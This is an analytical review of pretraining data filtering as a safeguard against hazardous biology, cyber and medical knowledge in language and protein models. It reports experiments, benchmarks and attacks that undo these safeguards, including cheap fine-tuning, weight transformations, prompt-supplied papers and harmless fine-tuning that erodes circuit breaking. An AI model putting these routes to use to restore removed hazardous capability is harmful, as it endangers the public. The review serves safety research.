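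A better experiment would train a coding model on data with only exploits, malware and competition solutions removed, from pretraining onwards. Researchers would train one version with security tasks in reinforcement learning and one without, then compare how well each writes exploits and how well it finds and patches flaws. The models would have to be large enough to write exploits if trained without filtering, so the experiment would be expensive for anyone except a major developer.

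## Training filtered models and measuring what they lack

To measure a filter's effect, researchers train two otherwise identical models, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. The UK's AI Security Institute could not make this comparison when it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro because it had no unfiltered version.

### Matched models

Researchers train two models with the same architecture on the same number of tokens, one from the original corpus and one from the filtered corpus. They then test both on the forget domain, on harmless neighbouring subjects, and on general ability. If the filtered model does worse only on the forget domain, the filter has worked as intended, but if it does worse on all three, it may just be a weaker model.

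Comparing a filtered model with another developer's model would be misleading. The most strongly filtered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained answered 39.9% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size from Meta, answered 72.4%. The filter explains only 12.9 points of that 32.5-point gap, because the team's own unfiltered model scored 52.8%. The rest probably comes from Meta's larger training set and more careful tuning. Outsiders can seldom compare a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, because developers rarely release the unfiltered version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* adds that model documentation often omits even the amount of data filtered.

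Filtering shortens the corpus, so researchers have to replace the removed text to train the filtered and unfiltered models for the same length. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on some of the remaining documents a second time. Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, started from a larger pool of documents, so that the filtered set had as many examples as the unfiltered one. This gave the filtered model new text, which a developer who had already used all the available data wouldn't have. Neither choice should matter much, since filtering removed less than a tenth of the documents.

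A filter might also remove many exam-style documents, which would make the model worse at multiple-choice tests regardless of what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. The unfiltered model's score on hazardous biology rose from 43.6% to 45.6%, and the filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap stayed just under 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it.

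### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch and tested them on WMDP. At the threshold they chose, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Guessing would score 25%, so they reported the drop as a share of the unfiltered model's margin over chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

This is the right way to express the result, but it makes a small change look large. The filtered model got about 29 more questions wrong per thousand. If the margins of 0.4 are standard errors, the true reduction could be between about 22% and 44%. The team also picked the threshold after seeing how models trained at several thresholds performed, which tends to make a result look slightly better than it would in a new experiment.

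The unfiltered model also knew very little to begin with. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

By this formula, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. Chen and colleagues call the models "medium" in size but don't give their parameter counts. The open models discussed earlier, such as Llama 4 Maverick, score between 75% and 90% on the biology questions. Anthropic's experiment shows that a filter can remove some of what a weak model would have learned, but it doesn't show how much a filter would remove from a model that could otherwise answer most of the test.

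On harmless subjects, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop at the chosen threshold. They tested chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, the whole of MMLU, mathematics, code and ordinary prose. For code and prose, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and converted it into a score:

score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

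A score of 1 means no change, and a 2% rise in perplexity gives 0.98. The mathematics results were noisy, with the filter appearing to help at some thresholds and hurt at others. The other four tests showed little damage.

### Guessing on the WMDP test

A test-taker can get 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, which is well above the combined biology and chemistry scores of both Anthropic models. Writers of multiple-choice questions tend to add details and qualifications to the correct answer so that nobody can dispute it, and they spend less effort on the wrong ones. One WMDP question is about the role of the enzyme RNA-dependent RNA polymerase in influenza. The right answer is the longest, and it describes copying RNA from RNA, which is what the enzyme's name means.

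O'Brien and colleagues measured the problem by giving three larger models the four options without the question, and the models still scored between 50% and 55%. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported knowledge cutoff three months before WMDP's release, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers. The team removed the 405 questions that all three models got right this way, leaving 868.

| Model | All questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 |
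|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Without this correction, a reader could easily take the filtered models' 40% as evidence that they still knew a good deal. But the reduced set still contains clues, because the team removed only the questions that all three models had guessed correctly. The published scores imply that Llama 3.3 70B would get about 34% of the remaining 868 questions right from the options alone, and the other two models 27% and 29%. The filtered models' scores of 34% to 35% may therefore come mostly from good guessing. Some of the 405 deleted questions may have been fair tests, though, since a model that knows biology can sometimes recognise a true statement without seeing the question.

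The second correction hides the options from one another. In this "cloze" version, the model receives the question with one answer at a time, and the researchers calculate how likely it finds each answer:

score of an answer = (1 / n) × Σ log p(token given the question and the answer so far)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by n keeps long answers from scoring lower just because each extra token reduces their total probability. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The team dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "both A and D" as an option, and kept 1,076.

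The cloze version probably underestimates a model's knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.4% on the ordinary test but 46.3% on the cloze version, though its knowledge was the same. A model can have learned a fact and still assign a low probability to the test's wording of it. The multiple-choice version overestimates knowledge, so it makes sense to report both.

### Scores of the *Deep Ignorance* models

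O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They stopped there because the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the ordinary biology test, and they used the rest of their budget to train filtered versions. Both main filters used only the blocklist in pretraining, and the weak filter added the classifier in annealing.

| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
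|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents removed | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Annealing documents removed | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| WMDP biology, 868 questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
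| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

On the multiple-choice questions, the strong filter removed 42% of the model's margin over chance and the weak filter removed 50%. On the cloze questions, the strong filter left the model at chance and the weak filter removed 84% of the margin. We can treat the two filters as about equally effective, since a difference of one or two points could easily be luck with roughly a thousand questions per test. The 868-question scores differ slightly from those in the previous table, which come from a separate set of results in the same paper.

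These results are stronger than Anthropic's. The drop is several points larger, though the unfiltered model started from a higher score, which left more room for a drop. The filters were also much less selective, and they shared source papers with the benchmark, which should favour them on this test.

Filtering hardly changed general ability. The weakly filtered model's average over the four general tests is almost two points above the unfiltered model's, but nearly all of that comes from LAMBADA. LAMBADA scores also rose by 8 to 10 points when the team trained the models on multiple-choice documents, so the test seems sensitive to small changes in the data that are unrelated to biology. On the other three tests, the two models have nearly the same average. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, perhaps partly because MMLU includes virology and medical genetics.

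The team also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice score more than filtering did, but lowered the cloze score less. A developer who looked only at the usual multiple-choice score would choose circuit breaking, even though it leaves the hazardous knowledge much easier to restore than filtering does.

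Some attacks change only the prompt. In one, the researchers put 16 solved questions before each new one. Filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered model under this attack, but circuit breaking resisted it better than filtering did, and models with both protections resisted it better than models with filtering alone. In another attack, the researchers searched automatically for a string of characters that made the model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then added it to every test question. Filtering resisted this attack better than circuit breaking on average. Circuit breaking made models worse at using a hazardous passage supplied in the prompt, an effect filtering cannot have.

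### Removing medical knowledge

Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of the pretraining data, as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and tried to keep biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, both token and document filtering brought scores on an Indian and an American medical exam close to chance. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on the American exam and on MMLU's medical questions. It also slightly lowered biology scores but had no visible effect on other subjects.

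They also had the models write free-form answers to common health questions, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Token filtering made them about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's, or as little as a twentieth according to another figure in the paper. Document filtering had a smaller effect. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly answered contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food, but named the wrong bacteria. One token-filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, several filtered models gave temperatures, apparently interpreting "cold" as cold weather.

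A filtered model's confident nonsense about health could hurt an honest user, so a developer may want the model to decline health questions. To test whether it could learn to, Rathi and Radford trained each model to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered models, whose training data had placeholders in place of medical tokens, refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would also explain why token-filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse questions about a whole removed field, but would probably struggle to make it refuse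 one part of the field and discuss another.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford's most striking figure is a "7000× compute slowdown" on medicine. To calculate it, they first trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted their loss on medical text against the compute used to train them. They then took a filtered model's loss and found the point on the curve where an unfiltered model would have the same loss:

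slowdown = compute used for the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

If developers split compute between model size and training text in the usual way, the best model size grows with the square root of compute. A 7,000-fold slowdown then corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters, and a 30-fold slowdown to one with about 330 million. The smallest model on the curve had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the models that Rathi and Radford trained. The figure is best read as "in the thousands".

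The number compares how well two models predict medical text when training ends. It doesn't mean that restoring the knowledge would take 7,000 times as much work, because someone who fine-tunes the filtered model starts with everything else it has learned. Rathi and Radford also acknowledge that loss is a somewhat generous measure for token filtering, since the method changes which tokens count towards the loss. The exam scores and written answers are more independent evidence that the filter worked.

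Filtering was also about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford started it 40% of the way through the training run. This fits the small effect of Moonshot's removal, which came only after K3's pretraining. A developer that filters only mid-training data to save effort should expect a much weaker result.

### Larger models

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew. On the removed subject, loss fell more slowly with compute C for filtered models than for unfiltered ones:

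unfiltered loss = a / C^α

filtered loss = b / C^β, where β is smaller than α

Setting the two losses equal shows how the slowdown grows:

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − β/α)

If β were half of α, for example, the slowdown would grow tenfold for every hundredfold increase in compute.

Roland and colleagues found the same trend in their scaling experiment, which used models of up to 5 billion parameters. They filtered out data on cybersecurity and nuclear physics, as well as Lisp code, but kept data on virology. On virology, the filtered models performed similarly to the unfiltered ones. The team trained three models at each size below 2 billion parameters but only one at 2 billion and one at 5 billion, so the trend is least certain for the largest models, which are closest in size to real products.

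Roland and colleagues' compute ratio is roughly the inverse of a slowdown, and their effects are much smaller than Rathi and Radford's. In a preliminary test on children's stories, removing four topics, such as alien encounters, left an average ratio of 0.78 on those topics, a slowdown of only about 1.3 times, presumably because the model could learn nearly everything it needed from the other stories. Medicine has a large vocabulary of its own, and Rathi and Radford's filter searched the whole corpus for it, whereas Roland and colleagues removed only specialist collections. A slowdown measured in one field is therefore weak evidence about another, and the smaller figure may be the better guide for chemistry or hacking, where a model can learn so much from the remaining text.

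A filtered model's loss on the removed subject still falls as the model grows, so the widening gap between filtered and unfiltered models does not show that larger filtered models are safer than smaller ones. With a slowdown of 30, a filtered model trained with 30 times as much compute predicts the subject as well as the smaller unfiltered model. Filtering therefore delays when models reach a given level of knowledge, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly training compute grows and methods improve.

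The trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Rathi and Radford call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi, who also removed medical text, warn that results from models of about a billion parameters don't show what happens in larger models or with truly hazardous subjects.

### What multiple-choice scores can't show

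None of the unfiltered models in these experiments could have given much help with a weapon, so the experiments can show that filtering removes knowledge but not that it makes a dangerous model harmless. O'Brien and colleagues state that WMDP tests factual knowledge and that real biological capability may also require using software tools and interpreting images.

Choosing among four answers is also much easier than producing one. Someone trying to grow a virus has no list of options and may not know which question to ask. A model could recognise the right reagent in a list but fail to suggest it unprompted, in which case its WMDP score would overstate the danger. The score could also understate the danger, since a model with modest recall might reason its way to an answer over several pages or run a search. The *Deep Ignorance* models saw instruction-style examples during annealing but had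 no formal instruction fine-tuning afterwards, and Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the effect of their methods.

Even if a test measured knowledge perfectly, the same drop in score could mean a large or small drop in risk. Suppose an attack requires 20 correct answers in a row, and one wrong answer ruins it. Reducing a model's accuracy from 90% to 80% would cut the chance of success about tenfold, from 12% to 1%. But if the attacker already knows 19 of the answers and needs the model for only one, the same reduction would lower the chance of success only from 90% to 80%. Real attackers can also notice mistakes and try again, so the reduction might hinder them less than in the first example.

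Multiple-choice tests are useful for comparing filters because they are quick and reproducible. To decide whether to release a capable model, a developer would need longer tests in which specialists grade written plans and advice on failed experiments from both a filtered and an unfiltered version after full post-training. Rathi and Radford's health questions are a small example of this method. The differences between their models were much easier to see in the written answers than in exam scores, which were already close to chance.

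## Testing whether the removed knowledge can be restored

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on the subject its developer filtered out. Researchers test how well filtering resists this by fine-tuning a filtered model on text about that subject and measuring how quickly it catches up with an unfiltered model. Most also attack models that have unlearning or another post-training safeguard, because filtering has to withstand more fine-tuning than those methods to justify the extra work before pretraining.

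### The *Deep Ignorance* attack

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their 6.9-billion-parameter models by training them on the WMDP biology papers, which they had also used to build the filter. Each attack went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. Each step adjusted the weights once, using a batch of 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens each. Of the four attacks on each model, two adjusted all the weights and two used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

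Earlier tests had been much shorter. O'Brien and colleagues list ten previous papers that used fine-tuning to try to recover dual-use biology knowledge from models with at least a billion parameters. The longest attack ran for 3,000 steps, with one example per step, and three of the papers stopped before step 20. The text collection also favoured the attacker, because it includes the papers on which the benchmark's questions are based.

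For comparison, the team also attacked models protected by two versions of circuit breaking. The basic version adds small trainable weights at six layers of a finished model. Training preserves the model's internal activity on harmless text, but on hazardous text it pushes the activity in a direction unrelated to the original one, so that later layers can't use it. The other version also disturbs the internal activity during training, in ways chosen to bring the hazardous knowledge back out, so that the model learns to withstand the disturbance. The team left out TAR, a method designed for tamper resistance, because it takes a lot of compute and others had found that it damaged models' fluency and failed to withstand fine-tuning.

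The team estimated that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training safeguards did. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model may have increased this resistance slightly.

The filtered models were less resistant to an attack that alters a model's internal activity while it processes the question, without changing its weights. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed on the cloze version, where the model can't compare the options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it mostly made the models better at guessing.

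### Harmless fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune open models on their own documents without meaning to remove a safeguard. To simulate this, O'Brien and colleagues repeated the attack with ordinary encyclopedia text instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models gained no hazardous biology knowledge. A company that adapts a circuit-broken model for customer service could therefore disable the safeguard without noticing.

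The difference makes sense if circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in place and only disrupts the model's use of it. Almost any further training might then undo the disruption, but a filtered model can't learn virology from encyclopedia articles on other subjects. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) adds that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning can fail against attacks without fine-tuning, because the harmful knowledge is still in the weights.

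Filtering doesn't make everything it targets hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of which was trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. The filtered model resisted only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was much easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. Their explanation is that a model needs precise facts from a small share of its training documents to give scientific help, but needs no particular facts to be rude or comply with a harmful request. The results on durability therefore apply to technical knowledge and are not evidence that filtering can make a model reliably refuse.

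### How much performance returned

Published descriptions of the *Deep Ignorance* attack give conflicting outcomes. Kyle O'Brien, who led the pretraining work, said that fine-tuning can improve a filtered model's performance but leaves it well below the unfiltered model's. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites the same experiment as evidence that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens.

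O'Brien's account is more reliable because his team ran the experiment, and it reports that the models resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. Fully restoring the removed knowledge would take more text or a better attack. O'Brien and colleagues say that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist, so a filtered model might not withstand 305 million tokens of someone else's fine-tuning.

An attacker may not need to restore all of the removed knowledge. With a much more capable model, regaining half of it might be enough for someone who needs help with only a few steps. The unfiltered model answered only 43% of the harder biology questions correctly, so matching it would not have made a filtered model dangerous.

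### Comparisons with unlearning

Other teams measure how much fine-tuning a model needs before it predicts text from the domain targeted for removal as well as an unfiltered model does. They compare filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their medical models on PubMed articles, using whichever learning rate restored each model fastest. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Undoing token filtering took 3 times as many as RMU if the medical words had stayed in the model's input during pretraining, and 13 times as many if placeholders had replaced them. The paper's headline figure of tenfold robustness therefore applies to the strictest form of token filtering. Document filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues used, was only modestly more robust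 than RMU.

In the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, further training on 13 million tokens from the forget domain restored the knowledge removed by RMU, an unlearning method. Restoring it after strict filtering took 92 million tokens. It took the same number after their own method, which steers unwanted knowledge into a removable part of the network.

Glarou and Jaggi found much lower numbers. Their filtered model, with about a billion parameters, matched the unfiltered one after fine-tuning on only 0.10 million tokens of PubMed text. Token filtering raised this to 0.23 million, and applying RMU to the filtered model raised it to 0.15 million. RMU had seemed far more powerful before the attack, when it increased the model's loss on medical questions by 4.69, compared with 1.27 for filtering alone. But most of the extra loss on medical text disappeared early in fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford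 saw the same steep drop, so a poor score before an attack is weak evidence of how long a safeguard will last.

| Work | Measure of recovery | Fine-tuning needed to undo document filtering | Compared with the post-training safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology questions | Over 305 million tokens for full recovery | More than 10 times as much |
| Shilov and colleagues | Loss on forget-domain text | 92 million tokens | 7 times as much |
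| Rathi and Radford | Loss on medical text | Measured as a share of pretraining | 1.5 times as much |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Loss on medical text | 0.10 million tokens | Not tested separately |

The token counts differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so something other than the strength of the filters must explain most of the gap. One likely cause is that the tests measured different abilities. A hundred thousand tokens is about 75,000 words, too few to learn medicine from. The model probably learned the style and common vocabulary of medical articles, which is enough to improve its predictions of such text. Answering questions about a virus requires particular facts, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models still lacked many of them after 305 million tokens.

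Batch sizes also differ between attacks, so comparing step counts is misleading. One of Shilov and colleagues' steps used 260,000 tokens of forget-domain text, more than Glarou and Jaggi's entire attack on their largest filtered model. It was also about eight times as large as a step in the *Deep Ignorance* attack.

Undoing document filtering doesn't seem to take more data in larger models. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the number of tokens needed fell slightly, from 0.13 million at 113 million parameters to 0.10 million at about a billion. Rathi and Radford found that an attacker needed a smaller share of the original training data as models grew, though filtering's advantage over RMU increased.

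DETER, the method that Glarou and Jaggi propose, scaled much better. It filters the corpus and then uses some of the removed documents to train the model in reverse. After every 50 ordinary steps, it takes one suppression step, which adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. In simplified form, with weights θ and learning rate η:

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × (gradient of the loss on kept text)

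suppression step: θ ← θ + cη × (gradient of the loss on removed text)

DETER took 3 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering alone in a model with 113 million parameters, and 20 times as much, or 2.09 million tokens, in one with about a billion. DETER barely changed the model's predictions of ordinary text, but it raised the loss on biology questions by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering. It still failed under the attack that Glarou and Jaggi ran, as did every other method they tested.

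### A challenge to the durability result

The case for filtering assumes that a model takes longer to learn a subject from scratch than to recover knowledge it already has. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that this doesn't have to be true. They give a tiny example in which the input x is either 1 or −1, the right answer is always x, and the model's answer is a × x. The weight a starts at zero, so the model's answers reveal nothing about the task. Its error is

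L(a) = ½ (a − 1)²

The slope of L at a = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then right every time. It learned in one step because its structure already suited the task. In a filtered language model, the remaining biology knowledge might similarly prepare the model to learn virology.

Rosati and colleagues also tested the released *Deep Ignorance* models. They transformed the weights in a way that required little compute and left the model's answers unchanged, but altered how quickly fine-tuning changed the model. They then trained the model on 1,172 of WMDP's biology questions and tested it on another 100.

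| Model | Correct answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 45.3% |
| Filtered, transformed to learn faster | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, transformed to learn more slowly | 42.7% |

They conclude that the reported tamper resistance was an artefact of how the weights were represented. The last row supports this conclusion, because the unfiltered model ended up below the filtered one. But the transformation closed only 8.7 points of the 14.7-point gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. The experiment was also small, with 100 test questions and three runs per model, and the results varied by several points between runs.

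The attack also differed from the original in important ways. Training on benchmark questions for 293 steps can teach a model biology, but it can also teach the model to spot likely answers, which raises its score in the WMDP format. Every model also had the same learning rate, whereas Rathi and Radford searched for the best rate for each model, as did Glarou and Jaggi. Some of the transformation's effect might have come from a better learning rate alone.

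The experiment is good evidence that a ranking based on one attack can be wrong, but weaker evidence that filtering adds no durability. Rosati and colleagues write that filtering can still be useful, and that they object to treating the absence of information as a guarantee. Developers who want to claim tamper resistance should therefore report the result of the strongest attack they could find and how much effort they put into finding it.

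### What an attack costs

O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* interprets this as the total time for all four runs on a model, and estimates that one run adjusting all the weights takes close to 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour. The estimate is plausible, since training a model of this size on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H200 could finish in 10 hours at roughly a third of its top speed. If each run had taken 17 hours on both chips, it would have cost $170.

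Filtering can be more than ten times as durable as the alternatives and still be cheap to attack, because 10,000 steps of fine-tuning cost $50, or half a cent per step. At that price, a safeguard that fails after 500 steps costs $2.50 to remove, and one that lasts 20 times as long costs $50. Even one that lasts 100 times as long would cost only $250. Fine-tuning is cheap because it uses little text. The attack uses 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion used to train the model.

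The $50 attack restored only part of the lost performance, so full recovery would cost more. A real attacker would probably also have to pay for several attempts to find good settings. For a model with ten times as many parameters, training on the same text would cost about $500. For smaller models, the cost is trivial. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training on the 2.09 million tokens that defeated DETER would take a single modern chip about half a minute.

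Computing is therefore not much of an obstacle for most attackers. The $50 estimate assumes that they already have suitable text, and it comes with a warning that some would lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a good dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars. That obstacle mostly disappears when the data is already public and well organised, as the protein researchers found when they undid their own filter for under $80.

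### Supplying the text in the prompt

An attacker can avoid retraining by giving the model the missing information in the prompt. To measure how well this works, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a paper in the WMDP collection. An expert should be able to answer each question from memory, while a non-expert should find it hard without the abstract and very easy with it. The researchers tested the models both "closed-book", with only the question in the prompt, and "open-book", with the abstract included.

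Both filtered and unfiltered models did well on the open-book version. Circuit breaking helped because it disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, whatever the source. Models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even though the supplied text contained the answer. Combining it with filtering defends against both routes of attack, provided that the attacker uses only one at a time.

No defence the team tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract in the prompt. Fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking, and the abstract provides the knowledge the filter removed. Fine-tuning on harmless text was enough to erode circuit breaking, so an attacker with the right papers to put in the prompt might not need a hazardous dataset. This weakens the argument that attackers will struggle to find good data.

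The test probably understates what a current model could do with supplied text. The *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on passages of at most 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, so they could take in an abstract but not a stack of papers. They also had no search tools. A model that can find, read and compare dozens of papers could replace much more of the filtered material, but the experiments did not include such a model.

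This weakness can be useful to the developer of a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter its model's training data and then let vetted users connect the model to a database of dual-use research. Rathi and Radford point out that a filtered model has to reason at length about a subject it doesn't know, which gives the company's monitoring systems more text in which to detect a dangerous request. Neither idea helps with an open-weight model, because its users can supply any text they like and run the model without monitoring.

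### O'Brien's reassessment

In late 2026, O'Brien wrote that he was somewhat worried his paper had been too optimistic about filtering. He said it had focused on what filtering could achieve, when it should have stressed that filtering is not enough for a model whose weights anyone can alter. He was concerned that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution.

O'Brien also withdrew one of the paper's arguments. In 2025 he and his colleagues had played down the danger of text supplied to the model, because a person who could find a passage could read it without the model's help. He now thinks this argument relied too much on the chatbots of the time. He knows how to program, he wrote, but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. His example counts against the paper's argument and also suggests that a lack of technical skill will stop fewer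 attackers in future.

Some people who replied doubted there was much of a problem. One had seen little about filtering from open-weight developers and asked which companies were treating it as a robust solution. Another argued that companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models under the names of their strong ones, so filtering hardly matters. A third had become more optimistic about filtering.

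O'Brien responded by citing Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. He noted that the company's own tests showed only a small effect from removing security data, despite headlines that the removal had curbed the model's hacking ability. His critic expected the weights, which Moonshot was due to release the next month, to be inconsequential. This one example doesn't establish that developers in general are relying too much on filtering.

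O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time, but to stop working as models improve. He wants open-weight developers to invest in methods that stop a model from acquiring the removed knowledge later or reasoning about it when it appears in the prompt. He thinks this will take new science beyond the known techniques. DETER addresses the first aim by making fine-tuning slower, but Glarou and Jaggi did not test it against text supplied in the prompt.

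## Filtering pathogen sequences from biological models

Developers also filter the training data of models that learn from protein and DNA sequences, usually by removing viral sequences. Most of these models are open-weight. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that they cannot infer a user's intent or refuse a request, so filtering is one of the few safeguards a developer can build into the weights.

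### What the models learn

Biologists write proteins and DNA as strings of letters, with 20 possible letters for proteins (one for each amino acid) and four for DNA. A biological sequence model learns from these strings much as a language model learns from text. ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta, learns to guess hidden letters from the rest of the sequence. Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute, NVIDIA and several universities, learns to predict the next letter. Its developers trained it on about 9 trillion letters from all domains of life.

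The sequences in these databases come from organisms that survived natural selection, so a model that predicts them well also learns which changes an organism can tolerate. To estimate the effect of a mutation, researchers hide one position in a protein and compare two of the model's probabilities:

score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

If the model gives the original a probability of 40% and the new one 2%, the score is −3.0, which suggests that the mutation damages the protein. A vaccine designer could use such scores to predict how a virus will change, and an attacker could use them to choose changes the virus would survive.

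### Filtering by ancestry

Protein sequences contain no words, so a blocklist or a language-model judge cannot filter them as it would text. Developers instead use each sequence's database record, which names the organism it came from. Taxonomy, the classification of organisms into species, genera and families, lets a program select every virus, or every family with a member known to infect humans. A program can also compare sequences to find close relatives of viral proteins in other organisms, such as animals, whose genomes contain the remains of ancient retroviruses.

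These labels are much more reliable than a classifier's prediction about a web page, but they have gaps. To build the filters for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues had to match nine entries on government pathogen lists to the database by hand, and add three hantaviruses that cause human disease but had no human host on record.

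Ancestry also doesn't show what a sequence does. A taxonomic filter removes a dangerous virus's harmless proteins along with its harmful ones, and it keeps bacterial toxins unless the developer adds a separate rule for them.

### The exclusions in Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data to avoid spreading the ability to design human viruses. They kept bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes using the model to design a working phage and says that custom phages could treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

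The exclusion left Evo 2 very weak on the missing viruses, and ScienceBlog reports that it did no better than chance on some tasks. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) compared Evo 2's mutation scores with laboratory measurements from 16 experiments on human viruses. The average rank correlation was 0.034, where 1 means the model ranked the mutations in the same order as the measurements and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to them.

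ESM3-open is the downloadable version of ESM3, another protein model. Its developers removed from the training data sequences unique to viruses and any sequence, viral or not, from the US government's list of select agents and toxins. They separately removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers found that excluding the sequences substantially weakened predictions about viral mutations and did little harm elsewhere.

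Despite the missing data and prompts, a user can still supply part of a hazardous protein. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites tests in which ESM3 completed known hazardous proteins from partial sequences and structures in a large fraction of attempts. Harmless data can also help. In *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model*, further training on human proteins alone improved several models' predictions for viral proteins more than for other non-human proteins. The gain also appeared in a model built on ESM3, whose training data had excluded viruses.

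A low score on viruses is also hard to interpret by itself, because protein models perform poorly on viral proteins even without filtering. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* tested ESM-2 on 41 viral and 33 cellular datasets and found that it performed systematically worse on the viral ones.

### ESM-2 with and without viruses

In an October 2026 study, Maiwald and colleagues trained matched filtered and unfiltered models to separate the filter's effect from this general weakness. They used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained every model on about 315 billion tokens, each a single amino acid. The data came from UniRef50, a database that groups similar proteins and keeps one from each group. Each filter tier also removed everything in the narrower tiers.

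| Tier | What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
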